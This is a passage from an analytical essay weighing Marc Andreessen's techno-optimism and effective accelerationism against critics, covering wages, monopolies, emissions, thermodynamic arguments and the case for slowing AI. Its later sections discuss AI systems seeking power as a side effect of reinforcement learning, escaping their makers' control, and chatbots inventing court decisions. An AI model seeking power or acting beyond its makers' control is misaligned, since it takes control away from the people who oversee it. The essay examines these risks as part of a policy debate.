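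The argument is weakest where it relies on "productivity", because technology can raise output per worker without raising what an additional worker adds. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make this distinction central to *Power and Progress* (2023) and illustrate it with an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog stops the man from touching the equipment. Output per worker is very high, but the owner has no reason to hire a second man. Wages rise when technology creates new tasks for people or makes them better at the old ones, and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

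Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many people also worked longer hours, in filthier cities. After 1840, wages caught up and grew faster than output. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new industries that needed more workers, such as the railways, as well as trade unions, wider voting rights and factory laws. Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Technology*, which discusses their book, argues that people choose how to divide the gains, even when it doesn't look like a choice.

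The best reply is that Britain's population more than doubled in those 60 years, and wages might well have fallen without the new machines. This supports the case for technology, but not Andreessen's claim that wages rise with productivity. Sixty years is also longer than most people's working lives, so a weaver of 1790 would probably have stopped working before wages caught up after 1840.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes Andreessen's related claim that profits and a welfare system never conflict. He says this is historically untrue, even if it might hold in principle. He gives no example, but America's National Association of Manufacturers fought the Social Security Act in 1935. Andreessen can fairly answer that rich market economies such as Denmark's pay for generous welfare, but voters in those countries had to insist on it.

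The evidence on AI's effect on jobs is still mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, and pay changed little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out an average change of more than about 2%.

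The two results can both be right. They come from different countries, Denmark and the United States, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay, a change that would barely show in an average across all workers. Neither result suggests mass unemployment or the predicted rapid rise in wages. Both also concern chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and later systems can do far more of a job without help. In June 2026, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed Andreessen's view that the largest economic effects are still to come. If he is right, the early evidence can neither confirm nor refute his predictions.

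### Do markets prevent monopolies?

The Manifesto states without qualification that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". They often do, because a firm that charges too much attracts rivals and cartel members cheat on one another. Some of the most persistent monopolies in history had a government licence, so Andreessen has good reason to connect monopolies with regulatory capture when he lists both as enemies.

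Technology markets, however, have network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. The largest network therefore attracts the next customer and gets larger. In *Network Effects, Origin Stories, and the Evolution of Tech*, from Andreessen's own firm, a16z, the economist Brian Arthur contrasts the standard theory, in which large firms run into diminishing returns and the market ends up fairly evenly shared, with the increasing returns he saw in Silicon Valley. In experiments, students valued TikTok 33% more and Instagram 24% more when their peers were on the platform too, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

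David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that sales in the United States had become concentrated in fewer firms, most of all in industries where technology was advancing fastest. A defender of the manifestos can say that better firms won, as they should in a market. James Galbraith (2024) takes a harsher view. He argues that innovation causes market power to become concentrated, and cites the names of the tech billionaires as proof.

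Two court cases show that markets prevent some monopolies but not all. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google, which handled about 90% of American searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's case against Meta, largely because TikTok had become a serious competitor. Competition eventually constrained Meta, but it had not done the same to Google after many years.

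Matt Prewitt, a former antitrust lawyer, goes further in *The Progress Paradox* (2025). The techno-capital machine rests on the idea that markets and technology strengthen each other, but Prewitt argues that they get in each other's way. In a very competitive market, firms earn too little to pay for research, and rivals copy whatever they discover, so a market that works well leaves little money for technology. The firms that can afford research are those that control something nobody else has, so successful technology tends to undermine the market. He thinks even startups fit this pattern, because investors pay such high prices for them in the hope that each one will become a monopoly or sell itself to one. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who told founders that capitalism and competition are opposites.

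Prewitt's main example is the telephone. After Alexander Graham Bell's early patents expired in 1894, new companies entered the market and prices fell, but Prewitt says nobody invested in long-distance lines or better switching. AT&T then bought many of its rivals with J.P. Morgan's money and won the government's tacit approval in 1913. It built a coast-to-coast line the next year and founded Bell Labs in 1925, and customers paid high prices for all this.

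Prewitt is right about the incentive but oversimplifies the history. Small independent companies competing with Bell adopted the automatic telephone exchange in the 1890s, while the Bell companies resisted it until 1919. He also relies on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who did argue that markets underinvest in knowledge. But in the same 1962 paper, Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitor does, because profits from a new product would partly replace those it already earns. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found in British data that innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. That seems about right, since a firm needs both some hope of pulling ahead and some fear of falling behind.

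Prewitt's account of investors also slightly weakens Andreessen's use of the 2% figure as a moral defence of his industry. The figure is an average, and it is low because competitors copy innovators quickly. A venture capitalist makes a fortune by finding the rare company that competitors can't copy, and so keeps a much larger share.

### Carbon emissions, then and now

Andreessen says that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago, "even without nuclear power", to show that growth and nature needn't conflict. The comparison is roughly correct. Americans emitted about 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide each from fossil fuels and industry in 2023, against roughly 16 in 1923. The choice of year matters, because a recession and a long coal strike pushed emissions per person in 1921 and 1922 below today's level. A safer claim is that emissions per person are back to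 about their early-1920s level, after peaking at around 22 tonnes in the early 1970s.

The phrase about nuclear power is wrong as it stands, since reactors supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. Andreessen may only mean that the country never built Nixon's 1,000 plants. But if gas had generated that electricity instead, emissions would be about a tonne higher per person, and if coal had, they would be more than two tonnes higher, erasing the whole decline since 1923. Existing reactors have therefore helped keep emissions down, which weakens his sentence but supports his case for building more.

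Climate change also depends on total emissions. The American population has tripled since 1923, and the country now emits about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide. This omission matters because the manifesto's author hopes to see 50 billion people on Earth.

Efficiency explains much of the progress per person. An American power station burned about three pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1920 and less than one by 1960, mainly because engineers wanted to save money on coal. Since 2005, natural gas has replaced much of the coal. Private drillers deserve most of the credit for cheap shale gas, though federal research and a tax credit helped them early. Governments played a larger part in the rest, through fuel-economy standards for cars from the 1970s, efficiency rules for appliances, pollution limits that made old coal plants expensive to run, and subsidies and state mandates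 for wind and solar power.

Trade lowers today's figure for American emissions somewhat, because other countries now make many of the goods that Americans buy. Counting the emissions from imports and excluding those from exports adds roughly a tenth to the American total. That is too little to explain the fall since the 1970s, but enough to remove most of the difference between today's figure and that of 1923, when America was a major exporter of manufactured goods.

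Gans gives the best general account of how such improvements happen. He says that technology advances by overcoming the problems with existing technology, which takes people who notice those problems and complain. His example comes from Andreessen's own career. The internet had existed for decades but was clumsy to use, and the browser succeeded because somebody took that frustration seriously. Similarly, Andreessen counts zero emissions among the attractions of nuclear power, but people care about emissions only because scientists and environmentalists spent decades warning about them, often under the name of sustainability.

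## How does effective accelerationism derive a politics from physics?

Andreessen defends growth with economics and history. The founders of effective accelerationism looked to physics for a firmer foundation. One of them, Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"), quit a machine learning job at a large technology company after three years. Nadia Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that he sold his car, moved back in with his parents and eventually took out a loan to start a company, filling his home with $100,000 worth of graphics processors.

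The movement grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter early in the pandemic. Many participants worked for big technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Verdon later recalled talented engineers crushed by bureaucracy and surrounded by people telling them their work was bad for the world. He wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes", though he admits his May 2022 announcement was partly a joke.

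Effective accelerationism gained support from investors, including Andreessen; Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former federal official. Some supporters added "e/acc" to their online names. Lonsdale called the movement a cohesive framework and an antidote to dystopian science fiction.

Asparouhova points out that many of these people had nothing to do with AI. She thinks e/acc appealed to them because it encouraged them to be proud of their industry after the public had spent years blaming it for high rents, loneliness and Donald Trump's first election. In an informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right. So an "e/acc" in someone's profile is poor evidence that they hold any view about thermodynamics. Citation Needed goes further and calls the philosophy a thin veneer on the industry's old impulses.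 That may well be true of many people who used the label, but the founders did write down an argument that can be checked.

### From molecules to markets

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and his co-founder bayeslord start with the origin of life. Their argument uses two concepts from physics, free energy and entropy. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in a dry log. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how dispersed energy and matter are. Burning the log uses up free energy and raises entropy, because the heat spreads through the room and nobody can put it back.

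In the 2010s, the physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter continuously driven by an outside energy source, such as sunlight, may tend to settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. He called this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord treat it as established. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

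They present the rest of history as a series of special cases. Evolution is one, because living things copy themselves and more copies use more energy. Intelligence is another, and it works faster because an animal can learn where food is within its lifetime, while evolution takes generations. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many individuals, and they compete for resources too. In a market, resources tend to go to the organisations that are useful to civilisation as a whole, which in their view makes capitalism a form of intelligence.

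The political argument starts with variety. A population adapts faster when its members differ more, because there is more to select from. The two founders argue that governments try to simplify society so that they can control it, which reduces variety. They conclude that heavy regulation slows adaptation and that it's better to let the market discover what a new technology is good for. They call this following the "will of the universe". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Verdon telling people who build AI in the human image that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

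### What Fisher's theorem can do

The founders base the step about variety on a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of any population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members' fitness differs.

| Firm | Size at start | Growth rate | Size after one period | Share of total |
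|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0% | 100 | 31.7% |
| B | 100 | 5% | 105 | 33.3% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 110 | 34.9% |

At the start, the average growth rate is 5%. After one period, firm C is a larger part of the economy and firm A a smaller one, so the size-weighted average is (0 × 100 + 5 × 105 + 10 × 110) / 315, or about 5.16%. In general, the average rises by the variance of the growth rates divided by one plus the old average. Here the variance is (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) / 3, or about 0.00167, and dividing by 1.05 gives about 0.0016, the same increase of 0.16 percentage points. If all three firms had grown at 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%.

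So the founders are right that selection needs differences to work on, but selection also reduces them. C will eventually dominate, the average will approach 10%, and improvement will stop there unless somebody tries something new, which is a decent argument for letting people start unusual companies.

But no firm in the example got better at anything. The average rose only because the fastest-growing firm, C, made up a larger share of the total. Selection favours whatever grows, including spam and tumours, so the average would rise by the same amount whether C grew by inventing a better battery or by dumping its waste in a river.

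Reducing variety can also raise the average. Suppose a regulator closes firm A. The variance falls from about 0.00167 to 0.0006, but average growth immediately rises from 5% to 7.5%. The physicist Steve Hsu put a similar point to Verdon in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview. Hsu, who is on Verdon's side, guessed that critics would accept as much variety as possible once the risk of the very worst outcomes was low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive inventions come from the unpredictable extremes. But the best inventions and the worst accidents are at opposite extremes, so mathematically a rule could remove the accidents and leave the inventions. Verdon's reply works only if regulators can't tell the two apart in advance. Often they can't, but Fisher's theorem has no bearing on what regulators know.

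Fisher's claim was also narrower than the founders' version. It covered only the part of the change that natural selection causes while everything else stays the same, and he expected a worsening environment, including better-adapted rivals, to cancel much of the gain. Similarly, three firms that spend more each year on advertising to steal one another's customers cancel much of one another's gains.

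### What the physics leaves open

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. Gavin Crooks showed in the late 1990s that, for a small system driven by an outside force, the chance of a process compared with the chance of the same process running backwards is

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the forward version is about 22,000 times as likely. This explains why eggs break and never unbreak. It doesn't tell anyone whether the egg will fall off the table in the first place, because the formula compares a process with its own reverse. The founders use it to rank different futures against each other, which takes a lot more information, such as which futures the system can easily reach from where it is now.

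In 2013 England used this kind of reasoning to find the least heat that a self-copying thing must give off, given how quickly it copies itself and how quickly the copies fall apart. Fast, durable replicators have to give off a lot of heat. But something can give off a lot of heat without copying itself, as a kettle does.

His broader hypothesis, that driven matter tends towards lifelike forms, is unproven. Computer models of simple chemical networks have sometimes behaved as he suggested. But in a 2021 experiment by England, Pavel Chvykov and colleagues, a swarm of small flapping robots tended to settle into the patterns in which their motion was least erratic, which is not the same as capturing as much energy as possible. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) endorses following the will of the universe, but says that explaining the emergence of life and consciousness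 will probably take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

The laws of thermodynamics don't determine how fast change happens, which is awkward for a movement named after acceleration. They determine which changes can happen without outside help, and chemists need a separate subject, kinetics, to work out how long those changes take. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Faster isn't always better, either. A tank of gas releases about the same energy whether it heats a house all winter or destroys it in a second.

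Verdon could answer that competition explains the speed, because faster growers displace slower ones. That's reasonable, but then the explanation is selection, and the argument doesn't need the second law of thermodynamics.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if England's hypothesis were proved, it would describe only what matter tends to do, while the founders want to know what people should do. In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained about writers who move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. People can resist a physical tendency, as they do when they put up banisters to prevent falls. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil.

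The founders' choice of words shows the shift from physics to values. Early on, they write that life turns free energy into entropy, but by the end they have civilisation turning it into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, but utility means usefulness to somebody, so the change introduces a value judgement that no physical law supplied. The argument needed one because entropy alone is useless as a goal, since a black car park turns sunlight into waste heat about as thoroughly as a forest does.

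Verdon has two better replies. The first is his slogan "accelerate or die". He told Manifold that everything alive is competing to persist, and that people, companies and cultures that stop adapting fade out. On this reading, e/acc is advice to anyone who already wants to survive, which avoids Hume's problem. A Techdirt essay that Pam (2025) reposted, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, objects that the slogan offers a false choice and subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative that its believers call inevitable. The first objection is fair, since societies can also move at speeds between these extremes, and plenty of cautious ones have lasted a long time. The charge of authoritarianism is less convincing, because Verdon's main fear is that one government or company will control the most powerful AI.

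His second reply is that physics offers a better measure of progress than happiness. He argues that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so it makes more sense to aim at survival directly and measure it by the energy a civilisation captures. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Energy is easier to measure than happiness, but pain matters to people even when it signals nothing about survival. For example, a patient would want an anaesthetic for a minor operation even if they were just as likely to survive without one.

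### The case that needs no physics

The founders' strongest argument does not depend on thermodynamics. They write that officials work from simple models of a society too complicated to predict. Information reaches the top late and loses detail on the way. If the person at the top is corrupt or mistaken, the whole structure goes wrong, whereas a bad decision in one of many competing organisations does limited damage. This is Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge with some control engineering added, and it explains a lot about why Soviet planning failed.

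This argument works better against planning an economy than against regulation in general. A government needs a detailed model of society to decide how many shoes to make, but not to ban lead in petrol. Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, provided they applied equally to all competitors and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

Part of the founders' case also weakens as AI improves. They argue that planners would fail even if they could observe everything, because they would be limited to models simple enough for humans to understand. An AI planner wouldn't have that limitation. Verdon answered in 2026 that any single system, however intelligent, can take only so many samples of its environment, while a market has many participants exploring at once. He's probably right that many explorers will discover things one planner would miss, but it's much less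 clear how large the gap would be if the planner could run millions of copies of itself.

### Must the future be human?

Andreessen put both founders on his list of patron saints, but he disagrees with them on an important point. He calls the techno-capital machine pro-human, while Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't care whether minds run on cells or silicon. They think intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and compare attachment to human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

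If the goal is for more intelligence to capture more energy, as effective accelerationism holds, then humans are valuable only for as long as they are good at doing so. This also weakens the movement's appeal to survival, because a person who supports acceleration in order to survive gains nothing if only someone else's machine does.

The founders care whether future minds are conscious, but they dismiss the worry about "zombies", intelligent beings with no inner experience, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and nobody has shown which kind of mind would win. If the founders are wrong, a galaxy of unconscious machines could reach the top of the Kardashev scale.

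Both men have been milder than their text. By early 2024 they had repeatedly said that they supported work on keeping AI compatible with human welfare, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". In the Manifold interview, Verdon hoped for a symbiosis in which AI helps people live longer and become smarter. But he also said that humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, that people may improve themselves genetically or merge with machines, and that purely artificial minds will exist as well. He was "at peace" with all of it, though many of Andreessen's readers presumably wouldn't be.

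### The founders and the label by 2026

Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023, against his wishes. Days later he gave his side on Upstream's *E36* (2023), alongside bayeslord, who still used a pseudonym. Verdon's company Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million by then, builds chips that use the random jitter of electrons in transistors to do the probabilistic calculations common in AI.

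Verdon was still promoting e/acc in 2026, under both names. He gave the Manifold interview at a conference in Berkeley, which he called "the belly of the beast" because so many people there fear AI. He said he now wanted a synthesis with his opponents. He was also working with followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston on papers that would set out the physics properly. He described San Francisco's founders as mostly sympathetic to e/acc, and said he supported the Trump administration's AI policy because it leaned towards deregulation.

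In July 2026 that administration offered to invest in Verdon's company, Extropic. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists up to $75 million for Extropic in return for a minority government stake. The letter wasn't binding, and the final award still needed approval. In its announcement, Extropic (2026) recalled that Silicon Valley "was built on public-private partnerships", with the government as first customer and first investor. Barbrook and Cameron had made much the same point in 1995 to criticize people who thought like Verdon.

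Officials in Washington picked seven companies to fund, which is the sort of top-down choice the 2022 notes warn against, although a defender could say that backing an unusual chip adds to the variety e/acc values and that any founder would take the money. The chips may do very well. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports that AI models designed for them are more than 100 times as energy-efficient as models doing the same kind of work on graphics processors. That would be a real engineering achievement, but it would not depend on whether the universe has a will.

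## Does the case against slowing AI succeed?

The founders of e/acc want faster AI because of their views about physics. Andreessen's reasons are more ordinary. He thinks AI will do enormous good and that the arguments for slowing it are bad. He makes this case at greatest length in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, less than three months after the open letter asking for a pause. He wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023).

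Andreessen starts from research showing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, including staying healthy and settling arguments. He expects AI to improve all these things by adding to everyone's intelligence. He predicts that every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor, and every scientist, doctor and political leader will have an assistant. He also expects wages to rise, new medicines to arrive faster and the arts to enter a golden age. He thinks even wars will kill fewer people, because commanders will make fewer mistakes.

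The critic Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, objects that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that good advice would help them do it. His objection also applies to the rest of the list, because intelligence helps people get what they want, and how much good it does depends on what that is.

### The five risks

Andreessen considers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality much worse and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last.

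Andreessen's discussion of whether AI will "ruin society" is one of the better parts of his essay. He uses the phrase to mean harmful output, such as hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen, who joined Facebook's board in 2008, accepts that every online service has to ban some things, such as incitement to violence. But he says that once a company has a system for banning things, officials and activists never stop asking it to ban more. He expects AI to become the "control layer" for everything, so he thinks it matters a great deal who decides what it may say.

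He wrongly says that "AI alignment" is the term for this sort of speech control. Researchers who feared human extinction had popularised the term years earlier, for the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. A company would also have to solve that problem to make its AI reliably outspoken.

On jobs, Andreessen makes much the same argument about productivity and wages as he later did in the Manifesto. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. Elon Musk's company Tesla, for example, used the money from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. Andreessen is right that chatbots spread quickly at low prices. But a product can reach everyone while most of the profit goes to a few owners, and Andreessen himself notes that selling cars to the mass market made Musk the richest man in the world.

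Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He answers that nearly everything they might do with it is already illegal, and that the police, doctors and security engineers can use AI too. The law won't deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, but Andreessen also wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. Otherwise he would let large companies and startups build as fast as they can, and put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

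### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition to explain why people ask for regulation. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was evil. Bootleggers benefited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that it could kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger after it passed.

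Large companies do sometimes favor rules that shut out smaller competitors. A licensing system costs a large company little but may cost more than a startup can afford. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested licensing powerful AI to the US Senate three weeks before the essay appeared. The banking example is weaker, because some of the biggest banks grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. The fact that they kept growing afterward doesn't show that the law was the cause.

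Andreessen admits that he has to answer people's arguments, not just question their motives. But he also says that anyone paid a salary or grant to stir up panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", and he later includes the whole profession of AI safety. That standard would also cover fire inspectors, who are paid to warn about hazards. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

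Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. *AI is Oil, Not God* finds that most of the companies supporting open models have a commercial reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips, Dell sells the machines, and Andreessen's own firm backs companies that use models or compete with them. Financial motives don't make these companies insincere or wrong, but because both sides have them, identifying who would profit from regulation is a poor way to find out whether AI is dangerous.

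Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dial of Progress* (2023) offers a more charitable explanation of why Andreessen, whom Mowshowitz considers highly intelligent, argued so badly. Andreessen may believe that public debate can't handle nuance and that society has, in effect, a single dial for progress. Any warning about AI would then turn the dial down for housing and energy too, so it makes sense to cheer for progress everywhere. Mowshowitz would also turn the dial up almost all the way, but he points out that the pandemic rules on masks and outdoor gatherings got somewhat saner because some people kept insisting on the details. He may be wrong about Andreessen's motives, but if he is right, Andreessen's essay was partly an attempt to move opinion, and readers have even more reason to check its arguments one at a time.

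### Is delay a form of murder?

Four months later, in the Manifesto, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Besides the moral premise that withholding a benefit is as bad as inflicting an injury, this depends on four claims about the world:

- Delay costs lives.
- AI will not pursue dangerous goals of its own.
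- Safety work does not need extra time.
- Whoever holds back only lets a rival go ahead.

The claim that slowing AI will cause deaths is the most plausible. If a slowdown delays a cure from 2030 to 2031, people will die in the meantime who could have been saved. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question was fair at the time, because the open letter would not have restricted specialised medical tools. It is weaker now that general-purpose models also do research.

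Andreessen has since weakened his claim about how many lives would be lost if AI were slowed. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly change will come in a messy world of 8 billion people. In June he told Girishankar, in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), that many of the biggest barriers are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. If slow approval is holding up a drug, a year's pause at the AI companies may delay it by much less than a year.

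A rough calculation shows what is at stake. It is an illustration, not a forecast. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year, which is roughly ten times the number that malaria kills. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. If the delay also makes extinction less likely, it saves 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the reduction in the risk. The two are equal when

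reduction in risk = 6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007

or about 0.07 percentage points. If a year's delay cuts the chance of extinction from, say, 5% to 4.9%, it saves more lives than it costs, counting only people who are alive now.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| What changes | Break-even reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| AI could prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 |
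| AI could prevent 1% of deaths | 0.007 |
| A year's pause delays the benefits by only a month | 0.006 |
| Preventing a death adds 10 years of life, and extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.02 |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 0.006 |

The row about future people is the most controversial. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many people alive today, which some critics find alarming. But one can favour some delay without accepting Bostrom's view, since the break-even point is already low when future people aren't counted.

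The result also depends on how large the risk is. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, a year's delay needs to remove less than a hundredth of that risk to be worth it. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to remove about a fourteenth. Below 0.07%, a year's delay can't be worth it, because there isn't enough risk to remove. And if delay makes extinction more likely, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, it adds to the expected deaths from AI as well as postponing the lives AI would save. So the deaths caused by delay aren't enough to support Andreessen's murder claim. The claim also requires the risk to be almost zero, or delay to be useless or harmful.

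The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the Manifesto and agreed with 84% of them, but he objected to accelerationism where AI poses an existential risk. Silver has a good point, and it shows how far Andreessen's professional instincts mislead him. The Manifesto praises "embracing variance" and "leaps into the unknown". This suits a venture capitalist, who can lose everything on most investments and still get rich from one, but humanity could not make up for an existential catastrophe with gains elsewhere.

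### Will AI pursue goals of its own?

Andreessen thinks the risk is almost zero because he considers fearing AI a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he still said that AI is best understood as code.

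A reader commenting on *The Dial of Progress* gave a better version of this argument. People who fear AI usually expect a capable system to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. The reader replied that a system learns to seek power only if its training leaves it very free to choose how to reach a goal, and that systems trained this way were nearly useless in 2023. That was reasonable to believe then, but the argument has lost much of its force because AI companies have since relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing long tasks by whatever steps work.

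The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published a reply to the essay. He pointed out that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. He also mentioned the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which is a weaker example because a laboratory leak is only one theory of how the pandemic began. But Chernobyl alone shows that people can own a machine, understand the science behind it and still lose control of it, and Andreessen expects AI to be better than people at nearly everything they do with their minds.

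Jacobs noticed a related inconsistency. Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate and offering a "machine version of infinite love" when he discusses its benefits, but as only code when he discusses its dangers. Even if he means only that AI will behave compassionately without feeling anything, it could also behave harmfully without feeling anything, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without wanting to.

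Andreessen also called the fear unscientific and asked what hypothesis anyone could test. That was a fair challenge, and it is hard to meet for extinction, because nobody could run the experiment and report the result. But his own claim that people control AI is easier to check. In his notes on the essay, Jacobs points out that chatbots have invented court decisions and then insisted they were real, though nobody designed them to do so.

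An accelerationist can answer that this is an ordinary bug, of the kind engineers find and fix in all software. That's a fair answer for invented court cases, which any lawyer can look up, but it's less reassuring for work that people can't easily check. The invented cases show that AI systems, unlike most simple appliances, can behave in ways their makers neither planned nor wanted, though this isn't evidence that AI wants to kill anyone.

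### Does safety work need time?

If AI carries some risk, slowing down helps only if people use the time to reduce that risk. Accelerationists have a good argument that people wouldn't. Engineers mostly learn to make a technology safe by building it, using it and fixing what goes wrong. Researchers who had spent the years since 2023 studying only GPT-4 would have learned little about models that can work alone for a day, because those models wouldn't have existed.

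Learning from mistakes works when people can survive the mistakes and see them. Nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, so smaller failures that people notice would have to come first. In his essay, Andreessen asked people who fear AI how anyone would know "when we are getting into a danger zone", and complained that they mostly didn't answer.

The question is just as awkward for Andreessen, because anyone who plans to fix problems as they appear also has to recognise them. Waiting for clear signs of danger before slowing down requires instruments that can detect those signs. Building those instruments is safety work, and it may well take time, though nobody can say how much.

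An accelerationist can reply that better AI will help researchers do this work. Andreessen wants people to put the effort they spend trying to ban AI into using it for defence. He may be right that AI would help, but that is a reason to time a delay carefully rather than to rule one out. Researchers would probably get the most from extra time once they had capable models to study and work with.

Mowshowitz thinks faster progress in everything else would make caution about AI easier. In *The Dial of Progress*, he suggests that people who want more progress are losing most of their battles, and so have come to treat AI as their last hope, regardless of its risks. If they could build houses and power stations more freely, they might feel less need to hurry with AI.

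### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Extra time for safety work is worth much less if a less careful rival uses that time to get ahead. Andreessen applies this argument to countries. He says the greatest risk is that China will "win global AI dominance", because, in his view, its government wants to use AI to control its population and will export the same system abroad. He offers Ronald Reagan's slogan "We win, they lose" as the answer, as Reagan did for the Cold War.

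The argument is strong against a pause by one country alone. An American pause wouldn't prevent dangerous AI if Chinese companies carried on, and it might leave a dictatorship with the most powerful systems. But Patel replied that much of the harm from China building such systems first would come from its probable neglect of alignment. If so, the United States would lose much of the benefit of winning if it neglected alignment to get ahead. Patel may underestimate China, since a government that censors its citizens has strong reasons to want an obedient AI.

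Andreessen's argument about China also fits poorly with another part of his essay. He says nobody can stop AI because it is only mathematics and code, "the easiest material in the world to come by", and will be everywhere, like air. If so, it is hard to see how either country could dominate it. He also wants open-source AI to spread without barriers, and Chinese companies can download it too. He could reply that dominance means making the products most people use, but then losing the race would seem more like a commercial setback than the greatest risk of all.

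The most capable AI depends on advanced chips, which are scarce. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so the post calls controlling the supply easy.

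Calling the scheme "easy" is optimistic, because finding the chips that already exist would be much harder than counting new ones, and the two governments would first have to agree to it. Still, inspecting a limited number of large data centres would take far less monitoring than Andreessen claimed was necessary. He argued that only a world government monitoring every computer could restrain AI. His argument is a good one against a country stopping alone, but it doesn't show that countries can't slow down together.

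The leading companies could also agree among themselves to slow down.

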